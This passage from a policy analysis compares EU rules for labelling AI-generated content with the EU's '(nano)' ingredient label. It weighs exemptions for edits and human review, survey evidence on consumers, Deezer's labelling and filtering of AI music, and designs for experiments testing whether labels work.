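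Removing a passer-by is a less clear case. The Commission says this background edit may be too insignificant to create a deepfake, but it requires a mark when an AI system removes a person in a way that changes the meaning of a picture. An edit that is trivial in a hotel brochure may therefore be serious in a news photograph of a protest.

This is awkward for the provider, because the duty to mark arises when the software produces the image. Many editing tools can make both trivial and substantial changes, and the Commission exempts only the trivial ones. A tool can record that it removed a figure from the background, but it often has no information about where the picture will appear or what the figure meant to the scene. The simplest solution for a cautious provider would be to mark every edited file, but many photographs would then carry a mark after only a colour correction.

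### Minor editing, human review and the particle threshold

The Commission has already moved the line between minor and substantial editing. According to the law firm Covington, the draft Guidelines required marks on AI translations and on black-and-white photographs colourised by AI. The final version exempts both. An overview published in August by Orrick, another law firm, is inconsistent about the change, listing colourisation as exempt in one place and not exempt in another.

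In the dispute over nanomaterials, France used a threshold of 10% and the Commission favoured 50%, but both could agree that a given pigment was 40% nano. People who argue about a retouched photograph may agree on every edit and still disagree about whether its meaning has changed.

A numerical threshold would not solve this. Suppose the law exempted any edit that changed fewer than 10% of an image's pixels. Colourising an old photograph changes nearly all of them and would need a mark, while erasing one official from a group portrait might change 3% and need none. The number of altered pixels has little to do with deception, whereas the number of small particles in an ingredient has some bearing on the concern about what they do in the body.

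Examples are therefore a reasonable way to draw the line, but they let companies choose the reading that suits them, as L'Oréal and others did with the nano definition. National authorities may also diverge, as France did from other member states. The Code reduces that risk for its signatories, because authorities will mainly check whether they have followed it. The European Commission notes that different national authorities will assess non-signatories' methods case by case.

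The human review exemption is more like the requirement that nanomaterials be intentionally manufactured. Both depend on what happened inside a company, which an outsider cannot determine from the product. An inspector who doubts that an editor checked an article will need drafts, notes or an approval log. Signatories of the Code that are not media companies must have a policy for such reviews, while media companies may rely on their existing procedures.

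The review exemption is better designed than a particle threshold in one respect. A publisher who avoids the label by having a competent person check the facts gives readers a more reliable article, whereas a supplier who adjusts a powder from 51% to 49% nano to avoid a 50% rule gives consumers nothing of value. This advantage disappears if publishers merely claim to have done the review.

### Too many labels or too few

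Businesses worry most about labels on harmless content. EuroCommerce (2026), which represents retailers and wholesalers, warned the Commission in June that broad rules could lead to "indiscriminate labelling", burdening companies and making the labels less useful to consumers. It wanted the duty in Article 50(4) to apply only where there was a genuine risk of deception. Writing for Google, Massin (2026) similarly warned in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that people will find it harder to get the context they need if overlapping AI labels and legal notices flood online content.

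The same worry applies to a nano definition without a threshold. The final Guidelines partly address it by exempting many routine edits, as well as AI-generated backgrounds that do not mislead people about a product. The worry is also much weaker for machine-readable marks, which nobody sees unless they look for them. It is strongest for advertisements with invented people, where viewers learn from the label that the person is synthetic but not whether the claims about the product are true.

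The opposite objection is that the exemptions remove labels where people need them most. Parliament made this argument in 2014 against the proposed nano label exemption for approved food additives. Reviewed news articles are a weaker example, because someone is accountable for their accuracy. But a reader who wants to know whether AI wrote an article still has no right to be told. Neither does a shopper who wants to avoid nano silica and buys a ham whose ingredient list can legally omit it.

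The exemption for personal use is harder to defend. The European Commission confirms that the exemption covers people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. A private individual could post a convincing fake speech by a politician without a visible label, while a shop would have to label an AI picture that makes its shoes look better than they are. The fake speech should still contain the provider's mark, but this will help viewers only if they run a detector or the platform displays a notice. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent markings on such content among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce systemic risks. Article 50 places no equivalent duty on smaller platforms.

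WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, focused on the marks themselves. It asked for stronger provisions in the draft Code on privacy, preserving the record of a file's origin, models whose weights anyone can download, and public reporting. Public reports on how well the marks work would be especially useful to outsiders, who have no equivalent of the laboratory test that exposed unlabelled nanoparticles.

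## Measuring what the labels do for consumers

Whether people want a label, notice it, understand it and act on it are separate questions that need different evidence. A questionnaire can establish whether people want a label, but those who say they do may never look for it in a shop. Only records of what people buy, play or share can show whether they act on it.

Most of the evidence on the nano label concerns what people want and what they say they would buy.

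### Do people want the label?

*Understanding Public Perception of Nanomaterials and Their Safety in the EU* (Tengler, Hamanová and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey carried out for the EU's nanomaterials observatory. In February 2020, 5,000 people aged 16 to 60 took the survey online, 1,000 each in Austria, Bulgaria, Finland, France and Poland. Of these, 87% thought they should be told when a product they were buying contained nanomaterials. They most wanted this for food, medicines, cosmetics, clothing, toys and household products.

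This is strong support, but the question made it easy to say yes. It offered information without mentioning any cost, and respondents didn't have to rank nanomaterials against other things that could go on the packet. Many also knew little about nanomaterials, as 35% had heard nothing about them, 54% had heard a little and 11% had heard a lot.

Demand for labels on AI music is similar. The streaming service Deezer commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% agreed that services should clearly label music made entirely by AI. Deezer sells its own technology for detecting such music, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

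In the same survey, 73% of people who use streaming services wanted to know if a service was recommending fully AI-generated music, but only 45% wanted to filter it out. So at least 28% wanted to know about the music without wanting to filter it out. Judging a label only by how many people avoid the labelled product would miss its value to this group.

### Do people notice it?

The "(nano)" label is easy to overlook. Aschberger, Rauscher and colleagues (2014), in *Discussion of a labelling and reporting scheme for nanomaterials in consumer products*, point out that ingredient lists are usually on the back of the pack and can be long and in small print. They wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

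In the 2020 survey, 32% of people said they always read safety information when buying a product for the first time, 60% said they did so when they had doubts, and 8% said they never did. These figures probably overstate how many people see the nano label, because people tend to exaggerate how careful they are, and someone who reads the safety information may still skip the ingredient list.

People who read labels only when in doubt also need a reason to suspect that a product contains nanomaterials. Given a list of product types, 45% of respondents thought cosmetics might contain them, but only 22% thought so of food. Most food shoppers would therefore have no particular reason to look for the word "nano". Even those who look will miss the nanomaterials in the many products whose makers have left the word out.

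A researcher could measure attention directly by letting people handle real packages and then asking what they remember. The European Commission has suggested an electronic label that explains the nano ingredients to people who buy cosmetics online. If shoppers had to click to open it, the seller could count how many did.

In music, people who miss the label have little else to tell them a song is AI-made. The Ipsos survey included a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song, and 97% of participants couldn't tell the difference. If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, about 12.5% of people would have passed by guessing at random. The much lower pass rate of 3% suggests that many people made the same mistake, perhaps by assuming that anything that sounded like normal music was human-made.

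### What do people think it means?

The nano label indicates only that an ingredient is in nano form. When Tengler and colleagues asked how safe products with nanomaterials were, 9% of respondents considered them safer than other products, 29% equally safe and 20% less safe. The remaining 42% couldn't decide. Being undecided may be the most sensible response, since nanomaterials vary too much for the question to have a general answer.

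People who wanted a label generally expected either a warning about possible risks or simple information about the contents. Under EU law, "(nano)" is simple information, but someone hoping for a warning could easily mistake it for one.

In an experiment published in *Risk Analysis* in 2011, Siegrist and Keller divided 1,382 people among six conditions and found that a nano label could make a sunscreen seem riskier and less beneficial. But the label's size, shape and position on the bottle may have alarmed people, so the result may apply more to conspicuous labels than to a bracketed word in an ingredient list. The experiment also measured what people thought of the sunscreen, and some who thought it riskier might still have bought it.

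The legal label seems to have drawn much less reaction. Frewer and colleagues observed in 2014, only a year after the rule took effect, that mandatory nano labelling of cosmetics in Europe had produced very little public response. People may have seen the label and not been worried, or they may never have seen it.

### Information or stigma?

Aschberger and colleagues argue that a nano label should be independent of risk, because being small does not by itself make an ingredient dangerous. They accept that shoppers may still read the label as an advertisement if they like nanotechnology, or as a warning if they distrust it. They also share the Commission's concern that the word "nano" could make a familiar food additive seem new.

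The researchers consider the ingredient list more neutral than a prominent "NANO" mark on the front of the pack. Where no specific risk is known, they think a compulsory front-of-pack mark would have little benefit and could confuse people.

Opponents of mandatory labels also worry about stigma, and they object to the cost of labelling and the risk of trade barriers. Environmental and consumer organisations, which called for nano labels on cosmetics before the EU introduced them, argue that people have a right to know what they are buying. In 2009 the European Parliament complained that companies used the word "nano" to sell products while opposing objective labelling requirements.

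Evidence about shoppers can settle only part of this dispute. If people have a right to know, they have it whether or not the label changes what they buy. The claim about stigma can be tested, but a fall in sales would not be enough to prove it, because some people avoid nano ingredients without mistaking "(nano)" for an official hazard warning. Among respondents who would refuse to buy cosmetics with nanomaterials, 40% objected that they were unhealthy and 10% that they were unnatural. Someone who avoids them out of a preference for natural products has used the label correctly.

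Even avoiding nanomaterials on health grounds can be reasonable. The EU's scientific committee could not reach a conclusion on the safety of several notified nanomaterials, and a cautious shopper may want to wait until it does.

Tengler and colleagues recommend more public information, partly because they find that people who know more about nanomaterials worry less. Their own figures are less clear-cut:

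| What people had heard about nanomaterials | Concerned about effects on their lives | Not worried | Don't know or don't care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| A little | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| A lot | 30% | 57% | 14% |

People who had heard more were more likely to be unworried but also more likely to be concerned, mainly because far fewer of them had no opinion. A campaign to explain the label could therefore increase the number of worried shoppers as well as unworried ones. However, the survey can't show that information caused these differences, since people who like technology may read more about it.

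The source of the explanation would also matter. Respondents had the least trust in politicians and in the companies that make or sell products with nanomaterials, and those companies print the label.

### Do shoppers act on it?

Only 20% of respondents said they would buy food containing nanomaterials without concern or more readily than other food. The figure was 28% for cosmetics and 55% for computers and electronics. The remaining 72% for cosmetics includes people who would buy nano cosmetics with some reservations and people who couldn't decide, so it is not the share who would refuse them.

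These answers came from a hypothetical question that drew attention to the nanomaterials. In a shop, people would be comparing price, brand and sun protection factor, and might not notice the word "(nano)". In the same survey, 86% said they would pay more for a product less harmful to their health or the environment, but this is easier to say in a survey, where they don't have to spend the money.

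In 2021, eight years after the label became compulsory for cosmetics, the European Commission concluded that the label's effect on consumers' awareness and purchases was still unclear. The Commission had to rely on the 2020 survey to describe consumers' views.

Companies' product notifications offer some indirect evidence of how consumers react to the label. Companies notified 3,556 new cosmetics with nanomaterials in 2016, a peak of 3,926 in 2019, and 3,444 in 2020. If the label had been driving away large numbers of customers, companies would probably have launched fewer such products over time. This makes a severe stigma less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The yearly figures begin three years after the label became compulsory, and they count products rather than sales. About 96% of the 2020 notifications were for colourants and UV filters, which some companies may find hard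 to replace even if the label puts customers off.

Sales data could give a better answer. When French inspectors find a sunscreen that contains a permitted nano filter but lacks the label, the maker can correct the fault by reprinting the packaging without changing the formula. Researchers could then compare the change in the sunscreen's sales with the change in sales of similar products whose labels stayed the same. Any difference would be good evidence of the label's effect, as long as the price and advertising had not changed and the inspection had not made the news.

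According to the Nanotechnology Industries Association, the Commission has launched the first full evaluation of the cosmetics regulation since 2013, which includes digital labelling. The Commission could use this evaluation to collect data on what the labels do for consumers.

### How companies use the word

In May 2007, the nanotechnology news site Nanowerk (2007) searched the websites of Kraft, Nestlé, Heinz and Altria for "nano" and "nanotechnology" and found nothing, although it reported that almost all the large food companies were doing research in the field. The labelling duty for food was still more than seven years away, so it can't explain why the words were missing. The companies may have feared how customers would react, or they may have had no nano products to advertise.

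Makers of other goods were keener to use the word "nano", which can attract customers to sports equipment even if it puts them off food. A Dutch search in 2012, described by Aschberger and colleagues, found 33 products advertised as "nano", including electronics, sports equipment, clothing and some cosmetics. Some manufacturers used the word for materials up to 1,000 nanometres in size, ten times the usual limit. Taiwan and Thailand have certification logos for nano products. This fits the survey, in which people were much happier to buy nano electronics than nano food.

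Aschberger and colleagues also warn that companies might reformulate products to avoid the label. If they did, the label could affect what people eat or put on their skin even if nobody read it. But a recipe change alone doesn't prove that the label caused it. Aoste promised to remove nano ingredients from its products after AVICENN tested a ham with no nano label, so bad publicity is a more likely explanation there.

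### A label that also works as a filter

A shopper who wants to avoid nano ingredients has to read the ingredient list on every product. Deezer is making AI-generated music easier to avoid. It began detecting this music in early 2025 and labelling it that June, and it keeps the tracks it detects out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. In October 2026, Deezer announced that users would be able to exclude fully AI-generated music from their search results with a single switch by the end of the year.

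This switch will let people act on the label without having to notice it each time. In the survey, 45% of streaming users said they wanted to filter out AI music, and Deezer will be able to measure real behaviour by counting how many of its own users turn the filter on. A low count would not necessarily mean that people had changed their minds, since many never open their settings and Deezer already keeps AI tracks out of recommendations.

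Filtering makes labelling errors more serious. If Deezer wrongly labels a human musician's song as AI-generated, listeners can still hear it and disagree with the label, but the song disappears from recommendations and, for people who use the filter, from search results. A label that triggers a filter therefore needs a lower error rate than one that only informs, and musicians need a quick way to appeal.

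AI labels are also far more common than "(nano)" labels. Companies notify about 800 new cosmetics a day in the EU, and only about ten, or roughly 1.5%, contain nanomaterials. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. That is up from just over 50,000 a day, or 34%, in November 2025, according to Deezer (2025). Labelling the tracks and excluding them from recommendations has evidently not stopped people from uploading them.

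Uploads and notifications both count new products, not what people use. AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening on Deezer, and Wendel reports that up to 85% of the streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts. If that share still applied, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

These low figures cannot be attributed to the label, because Deezer also removed the tracks from recommendations and many of them may have been uploaded only to collect royalties. Deezer could measure the label's effect by hiding it from a random half of its users, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how often each half skips or replays the AI tracks.

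### What people assume about unlabelled content

When labels are common, people may draw conclusions from their absence. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 new songs are AI-generated and a service labels 450 of them. Of the 550 unlabelled songs, 50 are AI-generated, so a listener who assumes that an unlabelled song is human-made will be right about 91% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no labels.

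This would benefit most listeners, but also whoever made the 50 songs that escaped the label. The harm may be small for songs, but it could be serious for news pictures, because the people most determined to deceive are the least likely to label their work, and viewers who are used to labels may trust an unlabelled fake more than they otherwise would.

The problem is smaller for nano ingredients. If only 1.5% of cosmetics contained them, a shopper who assumed a product had none would be right 98.5% of the time without labels. The French tests suggest the true share is much higher in some categories, such as eye make-up, so a missing label is more likely to mislead shoppers there.

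An experiment on AI labels should therefore measure how people react to the unlabelled items too. One group could see a feed of posts without any labels, and another the same feed with labels on some of the AI-generated posts. If the second group is more likely to believe the fakes that remain unlabelled, partial labelling has made those fakes more convincing. A third group could see labels on every AI-generated post, to test whether complete labelling solves the problem.

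The feed should also include true posts made with AI and false posts made without it, because a label about how someone made a picture doesn't show whether its caption is true. If the label makes people believe false captions less, it may look like a success, but if they also stop believing true ones, it has only made them more suspicious of AI.

The sunscreen experiment suggests that researchers should test labels at the size and in the position that people will see them. For AI content, that means testing small icons, such as the three free ones in the EU's Code of Practice, in a fast-moving feed. Researchers should also record whether people share the posts, because asking whether they would share them has the same weakness as asking shoppers whether they would buy a nano sunscreen.
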